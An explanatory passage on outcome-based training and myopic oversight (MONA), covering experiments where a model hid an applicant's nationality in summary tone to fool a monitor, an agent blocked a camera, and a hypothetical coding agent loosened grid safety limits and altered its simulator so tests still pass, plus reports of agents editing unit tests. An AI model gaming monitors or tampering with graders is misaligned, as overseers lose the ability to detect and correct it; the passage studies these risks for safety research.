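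In the second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than was possible without nationality, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference.

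The third experiment used a simple grid. An agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box in the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one.

In MONA, the overseer's approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. This is unusual for a training method, because it deliberately discards evidence from results and relies on the overseer's forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from the summaries, nationality had an effect again, because the tone of a summary influenced the copy's decision.

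A drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to find such a move. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as a program that stores the expected answer to each test. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose cheating they considered detectable. Running MONA several times and keeping the model with the highest total reward could also bring back the incentive MONA is meant to remove, as population-based training did.

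### Do outcome-based objectives become dangerous?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that objectives based only on outcomes tend to lead to catastrophe once an agent is capable enough. In its example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent couldn't do this, because nobody would accept its code.

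Their formal argument starts from two kinds of ignorance. A robot with random controls falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal may rearrange the world to achieve it. Marklund and colleagues call an average result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two levels. They then ask how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain to keep a fully informed agent above the threshold. Their lower bound is

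bits of information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the threshold lies above the level that a random goal would reach, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If outcomes are hard to attain, p is tiny, and the objective must rank a huge number of alternatives in case the best ones are impossible.

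For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound can be small. If the threshold is 0.5 and a random goal reaches 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, about as much as the text of a novel. The theorem is therefore alarming only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare or hard to attain, and nobody has measured either quantity for a real system.

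The bound also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People don't judge outcomes this way, since anyone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of equally good outcomes, and argue that p stays small if all the outcomes in a group are possible under exactly the same conditions, which is a strong assumption. If a group contained every outcome in which the grid runs normally, a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them, and p would be close to 1.

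A further premise is that the agent maximises a fixed objective with full knowledge of its environment. A trained policy may not pursue its reward, and Marklund and colleagues leave systems that stop learning before deployment to future work. The objective also need not stay fixed, because developers can correct it if they notice a fault in time. However, an agent that has altered the simulator has also removed the evidence they would need to notice the fault.

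Finally, the theorem covers only objectives that ignore how an outcome came about. It doesn't cover a rule against editing the simulator or an overseer's approval of each step, because both apply to actions. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, which seems too broad for systems trained partly on such rules. They also prove that an agent whose optimisation is limited strictly enough can do better than one that knows nothing, but the proof doesn't show where to set the limit.

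The argument supports the claim that a flaw in an objective can be harmless until an agent becomes able to exploit it, but it doesn't establish that training on outcomes normally leads to catastrophe.

### Outside factors depend on what the system can do

Whether something counts as an outside factor depends on the policies the system could learn. If none of these policies changes the factor's distribution, no subset of them will, but a larger set may include one that does. Longer training, new tools and greater ability all enlarge the set. For example, the simulator stops being an outside factor once the agent can change it by getting its code accepted.

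Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of agents that modified the unit tests used to grade them in order to improve their benchmark results.

Methods that were sound when the developer adopted them can also fail as the agent becomes more capable. A baseline that discounts website outages, for instance, becomes biased once the agent can cause one. The developer can restrict the agent's options, such as by running the grader on a machine it can't access, but a more capable agent may find a way around the restriction. The developer can't tell from a weaker model's records whether it will, because those records don't contain the actions that only a stronger model would try. The developer therefore has to repeat the test with each new model and include deliberate attempts to alter the grader.
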